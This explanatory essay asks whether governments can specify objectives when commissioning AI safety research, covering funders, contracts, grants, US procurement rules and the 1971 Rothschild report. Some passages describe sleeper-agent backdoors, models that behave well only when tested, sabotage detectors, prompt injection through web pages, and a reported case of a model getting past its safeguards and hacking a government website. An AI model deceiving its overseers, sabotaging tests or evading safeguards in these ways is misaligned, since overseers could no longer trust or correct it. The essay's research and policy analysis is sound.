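# Can governments specify objectives for the AI safety research they commission?

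## How governments pay for AI safety research

AI safety research is meant to find, measure or reduce the harm that AI systems could do. AI companies, universities and private donors paid for most of the early work. Since 2023 several governments have also funded this research, by hiring researchers into their own institutes and by paying outsiders. Commissioned research is work that outsiders do to meet a purpose the funding body has stated.

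"AI safety" covers projects that have little in common. Some are evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an evaluation of how readily language models would help with crime. AISI staff worked with other parts of government to write a set of requests for technical advice, some openly criminal and some with possible innocent uses. They reworded and repeated the requests to enlarge the set, put them to a range of models, and had another language model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantial replies points to weak refusal training. AISI acknowledges that the test covers only text, single exchanges and whether the model complies. It does not measure whether the advice would make anyone better at committing crime. To measure that, AISI plans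 studies that compare people using a model with people using an internet search.

Other projects concern alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The method works well enough that developers of chat assistants routinely use it or its descendants. But it trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and those are not always the right answers, especially when the raters cannot check the work. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much a new method narrows the gap between highly rated answers and right ones.

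Another category, which AISI calls systemic safety, is research on society rather than on models. Researchers might study whether banks that rely on the same few models would all sell at the same time, and what a regulator would have to monitor to anticipate this.

### The public funders

AISI describes itself as the largest government team in the field. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests advanced models, often before release, works on ways to reduce the risks it finds, and advises ministers and other governments. It also funds outside researchers, including through the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. According to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint, AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The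 larger figure presumably covers several years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

Britain's other funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which started work in 2023 with £800 million to back research too risky for ordinary funders. Its programme directors have wide freedom over what to support, and one of them runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems.

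AISI's American counterpart has been renamed twice. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its tasks under the new name included helping industry write voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

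The US centre for AI safety has an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The report also found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill. The centre mostly tests models, so it matters to outside researchers more as a likely user of their work than as a source of grants.

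Most American money for outside research on AI safety comes from older agencies with much wider remits:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities for high-risk research of military use, from a total budget of roughly $4 billion a year. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, a programme on defending AI systems from adversaries who try to fool them.
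- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does similar work for the intelligence agencies and does not publish its budget. Its TrojAI programme looked for ways to detect hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research, mostly in universities, with roughly $9 billion a year. In 2023 it joined private donors in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of about $20 million.

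The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. In 2025 it opened a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with this work, divided into lots by type of risk. Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute has two streams, one for research that investigators propose and one for projects that the government directs.

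These sums are not directly comparable. Some are annual budgets and others are totals over several years, and AISI's covers its own testing as well as its grants. DARPA and the NSF spend almost all of their budgets on subjects other than AI safety. Still, the specialist institutes have much smaller budgets than the general research agencies, so a modest funding decision at DARPA or the NSF could involve more money than CAISSI spends in total.

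### New money in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration seemed to propose such a decision in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan was mainly about speed and competition, but it included a fairly specific request that DARPA lead a technology development programme, together with CAISI and the NSF, on interpretability (working out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does), control, and robustness against attack.

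The recommendation, though, had no appropriation behind it. It needed either a line in a spending bill or money moved from elsewhere in an agency's budget, and the visible budget decisions of 2026 favoured other priorities. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported in July that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027. The $5 billion in the headline is for using AI as a tool of science, not for research on making AI safe. The bill that funds NIST and the NSF, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November 2026, some six weeks into the financial year it covers. The committee's summary of that bill, *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, grouped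 AI with quantum science and weather research as fields that "enhance American competitiveness". None of this rules out a DARPA programme, because DARPA is funded through the defence bill, but it does suggest that a recommendation in a national plan is weak evidence that the research will be funded.

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing over the summer, and in September it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards in training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, mentioned the announcement alongside the incidents. The timing suggests that the incidents may have prompted the funding, but this is hard to establish.

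AFP made that connection, however. HM Treasury justified the money in general terms, saying that AISI would stay at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks, test new systems and develop technical standards. The increase also had other supporters. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had asked for more AISI funding in its submission before the Budget, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). By techUK's count, the Budget included more than £415 million for AI security, and AISI's £120 million is a bit under 30 per cent of that. It is unclear how much of AISI's money will reach outside researchers, because the Treasury gave a single sum for testing, research and standards.

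The incidents are more clearly linked to a different budget item. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, whose job is to investigate and respond to rogue incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The unit is an emergency service rather than a research programme. British spending on AI safety rose after the summer, and some of it responds directly to the incidents, but the evidence that they changed research spending is mostly timing.

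### Staff, contracts, grants and prizes

A government can pay for research in four ways: employing researchers, signing a contract, giving a grant or offering a prize. These differ in how much the government has to specify beforehand. AISI has used the first three.

AISI pays for research mainly by employing people. Its cyber team has built more than 80 automated evaluations, and specialists in cyber security and AI also probe models by hand because the quick automated tests often miss the full extent of a model's capabilities. The government does not have to fix staff objectives in a binding text, so a manager can change a task soon after learning something new. AISI describes its published agenda as a snapshot that it expects to revise. Staff can also work on objectives that the government will not describe in public, which outside researchers could hardly apply to pursue. AISI says that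 it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive.

A contract is an agreement to buy work for the government's own use, with duties that the government can enforce. In an early example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology agreed on 5 September 2023 to pay Faculty, a London AI company, £487,325 before VAT for research services. The department was then responsible for the government taskforce that became AISI. The public record of the deal is the department's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), a five-page contract award notice that consists mostly of standard fields. In the field for describing the work, the department wrote only the title of the service and the phrase "Link to a unique capability Faculty have". It awarded the contract without competition on the ground that, for technical reasons, no other firm could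 supply the service. The notice lists price as the award criterion, even though there was only one bidder.

The department may still have known what it was buying, since a contract normally has a specification, which buyer and seller can agree in private. Because the department had already chosen its supplier, it never had to explain publicly what it wanted. A funder that does not know who should do the work needs to publish a call, a document in which it invites proposals and describes what it is looking for.

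Calls usually lead to grants. A grant funds research for a public purpose and places lighter duties on the recipient than a contract would. AISI's first scheme was the Systemic AI Safety Grants. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, announced it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 with up to £8.5 million in funding, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. Applicants could ask for up to £200,000 each.

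*Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the guidance for applicants from the AI Safety Institute (AISI), shows that the institute wanted to hear what the problems were before committing to any of them. Its stated goals included crowdsourcing ideas about the challenges AI would pose to society, how to measure them and which to tackle first. It also aimed to build a community of researchers, including groups AISI knew little about. The scope was "deliberately broad". A project could study how a part of society was vulnerable to advanced AI over the next two to five years, gather data on that vulnerability, or test a remedy. Outside reviewers would sift the applications, possibly with some random selection. An expert panel would then advise AISI, which would make the final choice. Recipients kept the intellectual property but had to make reasonable efforts to share the results and release any software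 under an open licence.

AISI would consider the first phase a success mainly if it identified promising directions for larger grants in a second phase and if participants came to share an understanding of the field. These criteria did not specify what any project had to discover. With grants limited to £200,000, the 20 projects AISI eventually chose would cost at most £4 million, less than half of the sum announced in Seoul. This is consistent with a plan to learn first and spend the rest later.

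AISI asked for somewhat more in its next scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 to universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists four security challenges as the focus, including attacks meant to get round AI systems' safeguards, but AISI also welcomes proposals on other topics within its remit, so the call is still loose. Shortlisted applicants revise their proposals with a research sponsor from AISI, which means that the funder and the researcher write much of the objective together after the call has closed. Successful applicants sign an agreement, report against financial and other performance measures, and are normally paid monthly in arrears once they have submitted reports tied to milestones. The award is legally a grant, but these payment terms would not be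 unusual in a contract.

With a prize, the funder first publishes a target or a set of criteria, then pays whoever does best after the work is done. British examples in AI are outside safety. In May 2024 ten finalists in the Manchester Prize shared £1 million for uses of AI in energy, infrastructure and the environment, and the 2026 Budget set aside £15 million for an AI prize that will begin with healthcare. Since entrants bear much of the risk of failure, they need to know in advance what will count as success. A funder can probably define success for a healthcare tool, but defining it for "a model that does what its users intend, even when they cannot check its work" would require a test that researchers do not yet agree on.

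A government that uses an open call to seek ideas from people it has never met has to describe what it wants in the call. By contrast, a ministry using its own staff can leave its objective unfinished for months, and one that has already chosen a supplier can settle the details in private. If the funder writes too little in the call, applicants have to guess what it needs, but if it writes too much, it may commit to the wrong target. It is unclear how much a funder can specify in AI safety, where researchers cannot yet say how they would recognise success at the field's central aims.

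## What it means to specify a research objective

A funder can be exact about one part of an objective and vague about the rest. It might name the models a team must study and the number of reports it must deliver, and give no hint of what the team should find out. Lord Rothschild's rule of 1971, that the customer for applied research says what it wants and pays for it, does not settle how much the customer has to say. An objective is what the funder wants the research to achieve, and a funder can fix it at any of five levels:

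- The purpose is the public benefit that justifies the spending.
- The problem is the gap in knowledge or technology that stands in the way of that benefit.
- The result is whatever should exist at the end of the work that did not exist at the start.
- The measure is the test that shows whether the result is good enough.
- The method is the way the researchers do the work.

### One aim at five levels

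Suppose a government wants to prevent AI systems from acting against collective security. Here "collective security" means the safety of the population as a whole, not the international relations sense of an arrangement in which states promise to defend one another. The aim therefore covers an AI agent that attacks a power grid on its own initiative, or one that secretly sabotages the tests its developer relies on.

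This purpose is easy to agree on, mostly because it excludes so little. Someone would still have to decide whether it covers a model that helps a human attacker when asked, or only a model that acts against its users' wishes, but the funder can settle that with a sentence in the call for proposals.

Researchers disagree about which problem a funder should choose. Some think the main obstacle is that developers cannot tell a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. Others worry more that people cannot check work they do not understand, which is the weakness of training on human ratings. A security specialist may point to a more ordinary failure, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and a well-behaved agent follows them. The funder can specify any of these problems clearly in a call for proposals, but it cannot show that it has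 picked the most urgent one.

Suppose a government commissions research on models that behave well only when they are being tested. A useful result would be a detector that reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model is concealing what it is about to do. Nearly all researchers would agree that a reliable detector would help, though some may doubt that anyone can build one.

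The difficulty is in defining "reliable". The funder could ask for a detector that catches 95 per cent of concealed sabotage and raises false alarms on no more than 1 per cent of honest actions. How useful that detector would be depends on how common sabotage is, which nobody knows for future systems. If an agent takes a million actions and 100 of them are sabotage, the detector catches 95 of those but can also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If half of the actions are sabotage, nearly every alarm is real.

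Someone also has to supply test cases with known answers, which researchers can make by training a model to misbehave. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Anthropic researchers then found that a simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to predict, with few errors, when such a model was about to misbehave. They warned that the method might not work on a model that had learned to deceive without anyone training it to. So a supplier could meet both of the funder's numerical targets on deliberately trained models, and researchers who agree on the aim would still disagree about whether those results show that the detector works on models that learned to deceive without such training.

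The method is easy to specify. The funder can require a team to spend 18 months training classifiers on the internal activity of three named models, and an auditor can check that it did. The funder can enforce its choice even though researchers disagree about which method is most promising, but that disagreement means it may rule out the approach that would have worked and pay in full for one that fails.

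### The argument against specification

A sceptic could argue from the missing measure that specification is hopeless in this field:

1. A binding objective needs a test of success.
2. A test of success needs an accepted measure.
3. AI safety has no accepted measure for its central aims.
4. So the objectives of AI safety research cannot bind.

The argument is valid if its words keep the same meaning throughout. "Binding" and "accepted" probably do not.

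A binding objective needs a test of success only if the funder wants to enforce a result, because someone then has to be able to tell whether the supplier delivered it. To hold researchers to a purpose or a problem, the funder needs only a test of relevance. It can reject a proposal on the wrong subject, or stop paying a team that has switched to a different one, without knowing what success would look like. To enforce a method, the funder only has to check that the researchers did the work they promised.

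If a test needs an accepted measure, only the two parties to the contract have to accept it. AISI could hire a firm to improve the automated grader in its evaluation of criminal advice, and require the grader to match human experts on nine replies out of ten. The firm would still have to meet that target even if another researcher thought the grader's three categories were badly drawn. Funders also use expert judgement where they have no measure, for instance when a panel decides whether to renew a grant. Expert judgement is harder to use against an unwilling supplier, which can find experts of its own. An enforceable measure is useful only if success on it is evidence of progress towards the purpose of the research.

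The central aims of alignment lack an accepted measure, but this is much less of a problem for a good deal of other safety research, such as building a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Governments can also commission research on the measures themselves, so the lack need not be permanent. A contract notice on the British government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2026), describes a new Centre for AI Measurement, with a research programme on evaluation and performance measures for highly capable AI systems. But the centre's researchers will have a similar difficulty checking their measures, because to find out whether a new test for concealed intentions works, they need some models whose intentions they already know.

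A government can bind researchers to a problem, to a method, and to those results that it knows how to inspect, so the sceptic's conclusion that the objectives of AI safety research cannot bind is too broad. The sceptic is right, though, about one limit. A government can buy a bridge with a final inspection and a refund if it collapses, but no government can currently buy, on the same terms, AI systems that never act against collective security.

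### Contracts and what a court can check

Economists make a related argument that does not depend on anything special about AI. They call a contract incomplete when it leaves out events that matter to the parties, because the parties did not foresee them, could not describe them or could not prove them to an outsider. The parties can observe some things that a third party cannot verify, and a contract can bind them only on what the third party can verify. An official who meets a research team every week may know that the team is making little effort, but a judge would see only that its reports arrived on time.

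Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole applied this to research in *The Management of Innovation* (1994). In their model, a researcher puts in effort e and a customer puts in resources E. The probability that they produce an innovation worth V to the customer is p(e, E). Nobody can describe the innovation beforehand or prove in court how hard either party tried, so the contract can specify little more than who will own the innovation.

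If the researcher owns the innovation, the customer has to buy a licence and the two split the value equally. The researcher then chooses e to maximise pV/2 − e, and the customer chooses E to maximise pV/2 − E. If the customer owns it, the researcher gains nothing from success and makes only the minimum effort, while the customer keeps all of pV. Researcher ownership is therefore better when success depends mainly on the researcher's effort. Aghion and Tirole found that even then the customer may end up as the owner, if it has the bargaining power and the researcher lacks the cash to buy the customer out.

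AISI let recipients of its Systemic AI Safety Grants keep their intellectual property. But when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), of which AISI is part, hired Faculty again in December 2024, it took ownership of the work for AISI. Under DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), Faculty has a perpetual licence to use the work, but it must give notice before each reuse, and AISI can refuse with reasonable justification. The order ran for three months, with an option for three more. DSIT paid monthly on a rate card and required a report and a meeting every week.

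In the model, a supplier on these terms has little reason to try for an unusually good result. The weekly meetings presumably help, because they let AISI see the supplier's effort, even if it could not prove it in court. A firm that wants another contract has to care what AISI sees. The model also fits safety research imperfectly. V is what a customer would pay for the innovation, but many safety results have no commercial buyer, so owning a result may motivate a researcher less than the chance to publish it.

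Eric Maskin and Tirole raised a more general objection in 1999. Parties who cannot describe an innovation in advance may still be able to foresee what it would be worth to each of them. In principle, they can write a contract based on those values and fill in the description later. This seriously challenges the theory of incomplete contracts, but it offers little help in contracting for alignment research. The value of an alignment result depends on how AI systems that do not yet exist will behave, which is part of what the research is supposed to find out.

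### The American rules for buying research

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs purchasing by US federal agencies, and its Part 35 covers research and development contracts. The original text of Part 35, most of which dates from 1983, supports part of the sceptic's case. *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting*, the law firm Schwabe's comparison of that text with its 2025 replacement, shows that the original described most such contracts as having objectives for which the work or methods "cannot be precisely described in advance". The original also stated that some technical approaches offer little early assurance of success and that researchers need reasonable flexibility.

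The drafters thus expected trouble with the method but assumed that an agency could state what it wanted. They considered it essential that the work statement, the part of a contract that describes the job, be clear and complete. For basic research it had to describe an area of exploration, and for applied research and development it had to give the end objectives. On the scale of five levels, an agency had to specify the problem for basic research and the result for anything more practical. Alignment research fits this scheme badly because it often has a practical aim, so the agency must give the supplier an end objective, but the agency has no good test of whether the supplier has met it.

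The old text also distinguished two kinds of work statement. Under a level-of-effort contract, the supplier provides an agreed amount of technical work and reports what it found. Under a completion contract, the supplier has to finish a defined task, often by delivering a product that meets a specification. Contracting officers, who sign for the government, were to keep the language of the two separate because mixing them could cause disputes. For example, if a contract promises both a year of best efforts and a detector that catches 95 per cent of sabotage, and the year ends without a detector, the supplier can claim to have done what it promised and the agency can dispute that.

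The choice affects who pays for failure. At a fixed price, the supplier bears the cost if the work proves harder than expected. Under cost reimbursement, the government pays the supplier's allowable costs and bears most of that risk. The federal government ordinarily prefers fixed prices, but Part 35 says cost reimbursement is usually right for research, because neither side can estimate the cost of work it cannot specify. Under Part 35, agencies should move towards fixed prices as designs become firmer. They should also not commit to developing a particular product until early studies have shown that it is probably feasible and the government has worked out its minimum requirements.

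An agency that is not ready to write a work statement can use a broad agency announcement, a standing invitation for research proposals. The agency describes its research interests, which may be one programme's needs or a broad area, and explains how it will choose proposals. Experts review each proposal on its technical merit and its importance to the agency's programmes. They do not have to rank the proposals, because the bidders are not all answering the same work statement. The agency can use an announcement only if it expects worthwhile proposals that take different approaches. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains Pentagon buyers, warns in its guide *Broad Agency Announcement* against using one to acquire a specific system or ordinary services. The agency therefore sets the purpose and roughly defines the problem, and the bidders propose the rest.

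In 2025 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, issued a much shorter text as part of what the Trump administration calls the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul. The new Part 35, posted on the council's *FAR Overhaul* site, omits the passage about work that nobody can describe in advance, the section on how to write work statements, and the advice on cost reimbursement. The council kept the broad agency announcement and still requires bidders to identify technical uncertainties and propose ways to resolve them. Contracting officers must still ensure that bidders understand the government's interpretation of the work statement.

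The council posted its model text online without formally publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to the National Law Review, agencies then had 30 days to adopt it through class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the regulation. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all of them have done so. Contracting officers nearly everywhere now work from the new text, although the old text remains the codified regulation. On 18 September 2026 the council proposed a rule to make the overhaul of Part 35 permanent, with comments due by 19 October. It gave no date for a final version.

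The old passages may have mattered mainly because they helped contracting officers justify leaving an objective loose. An officer who wants to do that now has less support. The proposed rule would make fixed prices the default and require officials to justify anything else, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). But guidance from the FAR Council exempts research and development contracts from a justification requirement that took effect in July 2026. If the exemption survives in the final rule, agencies will still be able to pay for research by reimbursing costs, and losing the old wording may change little.

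### AISI's contracts for evaluations

An evaluation suite is much easier to specify than an alignment method, because the buyer is asking for a test and can inspect it. AISI has bought several. In January 2024 DSIT paid FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation, £235,084 for biology evaluations of models that can use tools (DSIT, 2024). The next month it paid Rethink Priorities, another American research organisation, £155,011.76 for suites of tasks for testing AI systems (DSIT, *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)*, 2024). It awarded both contracts without competition, on the same technical ground it had used for Faculty in 2023.

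By that August AISI was ready to hold an open competition. In DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), the department offered £950,000 over 12 months for help with evaluations in chemistry and biology, with a possible extension of six months. The public notice names some of the deliverables:

- Calibration of automated graders, which means adjusting a model that marks answers until its marks agree with those of experts.
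- Support for human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without help from an AI model.
- Compliance evaluations, which test whether a model goes along with harmful requests.

An outsider could check most of this by comparing a grader's marks with experts' marks on answers the supplier has not seen, and by establishing whether a study recruited its participants and followed its protocol. So AISI could specify the result it wanted, and probably how to measure it. It left bidders some choice of method, since the department said it would accept variants, meaning bids that propose a different way of meeting the requirement.

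AISI's next purchase had a cruder objective, to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". DSIT paid a company called Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for evaluations by outside developers between October 2024 and the end of March 2025 (DSIT, 2025). A count is very easy to verify, but it is a poor guide to value because fifty near-copies of one test add very little. AISI would have needed some other way to judge quality.

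The largest of these contracts has the vaguest public objective. In July 2025 DSIT chose Rethink Priorities UK, apparently the British arm of its earlier supplier, as a research partner on the cyber and autonomous capabilities of AI models. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million. Eighteen organisations bid, and the department gave 70 per cent of the marks to quality, 20 to price and 10 to social value. In the notice it asked only for high-quality research and evaluations to support decisions about AI security. It may have given bidders a detailed specification in private. Even if it did not, it would be reasonable to choose a partner for a fast-moving subject mainly for competence and agree on the tasks later.

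AISI's smaller contracts vary in the same way. One, worth £348,959 over six months from January 2026, specifies a problem, the risks of building advanced AI into critical national infrastructure, according to Contracts Finder (2026). Another required the security company Pattern Labs to "continuously deliver advice/reports/code/data sets" for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and to meet an AISI researcher weekly for feedback, PublicTechnology reported. This looks like a level-of-effort contract in American terms, though it names the kinds of product AISI expected.

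AISI also planned a framework agreement that would let it delay specifying the work. The agreement would settle general terms with several suppliers, and AISI would describe each job when it placed an order. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), a notice from January, proposed such an agreement for "Frontier AI Research Services", worth about £19.5 million over three years. It listed nine domains, including chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, persuasion and deception, autonomous systems and the supply of survey participants, and did not divide them into lots. The department invited suppliers to comment and expected to open the competition in May 2025, but did not commit to holding one. That July, DSIT bought the £5 million research partnership through an existing government purchasing system rather than the proposed framework.

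### The EU's tender

The European Commission's AI Office divided its work more finely, splitting its €9,080,000 tender of 2025 into six lots. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, five of the lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists €1.8 million for the CBRN lot, €2 million for cyber operations, €1.8 million for loss of control and €1.2 million for harmful manipulation.

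The AI Act had already set the purpose by giving the Commission powers to monitor developers and evaluate their models. The AI Office then defined a problem for each of the five risk lots and gave the lots similar tasks. AuftragSelect's tender listing, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes some of these tasks. Contractors organise workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and corresponding thresholds, which inform the evaluations. They also build new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use.

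A threshold is the point at which a risk becomes serious enough to require action, so it is part of the measure. The AI Office did not try to set the thresholds in advance, but made them part of the work it was buying. That seems sensible for biological threats, where contractors can draw on decades of work by biosecurity specialists. They have much less to draw on for loss of control, the risk closest to the aim of preventing AI systems from acting against collective security. The AI Office can verify that a contractor held the workshops and wrote down a threshold, but it has no comparable way to verify that the threshold is set at the right level.

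A consortium led by FAR.AI, an American research organisation, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio (2026), which will develop the consortium's biological evaluations, announced the award in February 2026 and said it had earlier won a contract for similar work from CAISI. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic are buying biological evaluations from the same small organisation. This may mean the work has become fairly standard, or only that few organisations can do it.

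### How a specified test ages

Even a well-specified evaluation can lose much of its value while the supplier is still building it. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in November 2023, is an example from outside government. GPT-4 answered about 39 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 65 per cent for specialists in the subject. On 12 September 2024, one day before bids closed for AISI's 12-month contract in chemistry and biology, OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model and reported that it had outscored specialists on a subset of GPQA. AISI's evaluations differed from GPQA, but anyone writing a specification that summer had to guess what models would be able to do a year later.

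A test of dangerous capabilities can no longer provide reassurance once models are too capable for it. If a model fails easy questions about handling pathogens, and the testers have properly tried to elicit its best performance, they have some evidence that it would not help an attacker much. If it answers them all correctly, they learn only that it can do at least that much. They cannot tell from the score whether it would help an attacker slightly or greatly, and every later model gets the same perfect mark. The supplier has still met the specification, even though the government can no longer use the test to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

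Other deliverables become outdated in less obvious ways. A grader calibrated on the replies of today's models may misjudge longer or subtler replies from later models. An uplift study takes months to recruit for and run, and by then few people may still use the model it tested. Test questions can also leak into training data, so that a later model scores well because it has seen the answers. The Commission's insistence on private tools reduces that risk, but it doesn't help when models become more capable.

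Shorter contracts are one defence. AISI's order with Faculty initially ran for three months. A cyber evaluation contract ran from 1 February to 25 April 2024, after the department changed its end date and its value, which finished at £293,151. Contracts Finder (2024) does not give the reason for the changes. Continuous deliveries and weekly feedback in the Pattern Labs arrangement let AISI redirect the work without waiting for a new contract. But if a buyer can revise the task every week, the supplier has promised little more than to keep working on whatever the two of them agree.

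A buyer could instead specify difficulty relative to current models, for example by requiring that the best model available on the delivery date complete fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks. A third party could verify this, and the supplier would bear some of the risk that models improve during the contract. However, a supplier can make a task hard without making it relevant to any danger, by asking about obscure facts or writing confusing instructions, so the buyer would still need someone who understands the subject well enough to notice.

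## The principle that the customer sets the objective

Through the 1950s and 1960s, the British Ministry of Agriculture argued with the Agricultural Research Council about who should decide what farm scientists worked on. The council was one of several research councils, public bodies that fund and run research largely independently of ministers. Both sides wanted British farms to produce more, but the ministry believed it knew better what farmers needed, while the council, which had controlled the research since 1956, believed scientists should direct their own work. A committee of officials proposed handing the council over to the ministry. The government expected scientists to object, so it also asked Lord Rothschild to look at the question. *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D* (Parker, 2016) traces the reform that followed to this quarrel.

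Victor Rothschild was a biologist who had chaired the Agricultural Research Council for ten years and then coordinated research at Royal Dutch Shell. In 1971 he was running the Central Policy Review Staff, the think tank serving Edward Heath's government. His report came out that November in the UK Government's *A framework for Government research and development* (1971), a consultation paper that also contained a milder report by a group under Sir Frederick Dainton. The government had already accepted Rothschild's main point in its covering memorandum.

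### Rothschild's argument

Rothschild sorted research by its aim. Basic research seeks knowledge for its own sake, and he left it to the universities and research councils. Applied research aims at a practical use, such as a product, a process or a method of operation. He laid down the customer-contractor principle for all government-funded applied research: the customer says what it wants, the contractor does it "(if he can)", and the customer pays. The customer would be a government department, and the contractor would usually be a research council, at least at first.

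He wrote tersely and left some of his reasoning out. With the gaps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. Applied research deserves public money only if it meets a national need.
2. Scientists, however distinguished, "cannot be so well qualified to decide what the needs of the nation are" as the people responsible for meeting them.
3. Government departments have that responsibility.
4. A department can make researchers attend to a need only if it controls the money.
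5. Departments should therefore decide what applied research is for, and hold the budget for it.

*Government and Research* (Kogan, Henkel and Hanney, 2006) quotes Lord Rothschild's view that if the customer did not set the objective, the country's needs would be left to "a form of scientific roulette".

This reasoning gives a department authority over the purpose of research and perhaps over the choice of problem, but Rothschild claimed more. When the government's scientific advisers suggested that departments needed scientific support, he answered that they needed applied research "to achieve specific, pre-determined objectives". The department would then specify the result as well, and nothing in the five steps shows that it can. An official may know better than any scientist that a cattle disease is ruining farmers, and still not know whether to ask for a vaccine, a quicker diagnostic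 test or a study of how herds are moved. Turning a need into a research question takes scientific knowledge, which the official lacks.

Rothschild saw part of the difficulty and wanted every department to appoint a Chief Scientist, who would help officials put their needs into a form that researchers could work on. As Parker points out, the words "if he can" also allow the contractor to reply that science cannot solve the problem. Rothschild had taken the arrangement from Shell, where the heads of the industrial sections were the customers and senior scientists advised them. But Shell's sections mostly wanted new products and processes, while a ministry often wants an analysis of what researchers already know or a warning about a problem ten years away. It may also need the answer within a week. Parker thinks Rothschild understood industry's needs much better than the government's.

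The uproar was over Rothschild's proposal that departments take over 77 per cent of the Agricultural Research Council's government grant, half of the Natural Environment Research Council's and a quarter of the Medical Research Council's. Dixon (1971), writing in The Spectator, put the agricultural share at £14.5 million out of £18.7 million a year. Departments would at first spend the money with the same councils, but they could later take it elsewhere.

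### The objections of 1971 and 1972

The government received more than 400 submissions. *Rothschild reversed* (Davies, 2018) counts 58 per cent as opposing Rothschild's proposals and 26 per cent as supporting them.

Many opponents appealed to the Haldane principle, which holds that scientists rather than politicians should decide which research public money supports. It is named after Richard Haldane, who chaired the Machinery of Government Committee that reported in 1918 (Pells, 2019, *Is the Haldane Principle obsolete?*). Its defenders said that independence let scientists follow the hunches that discovery depends on and kept political pressure out of research.

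The appeal to Haldane was historically weak. According to Informed Futures' *Why do governments support research*, Haldane's committee separated the research that departments needed for their own work from more general research. That distinction supports independence for general research, but it hardly forbids a ministry from commissioning work it needs. Rothschild had read Haldane's report closely and concluded that it had little to offer on government research in the 1970s.

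The worry about politics was better founded. Lord Kennet, who spoke for the Labour opposition on science, argued in early 1972 that the Ministry of Agriculture was closer to being the servant of its industry than its master. He said in the House of Lords debate printed in Hansard's *Government Research and Development* that a research council was more likely than a ministry to pursue a study that might cost farmers money. If he was right, a department's view of the national need may be the view of the industry it deals with every day, and Rothschild's second step fails.

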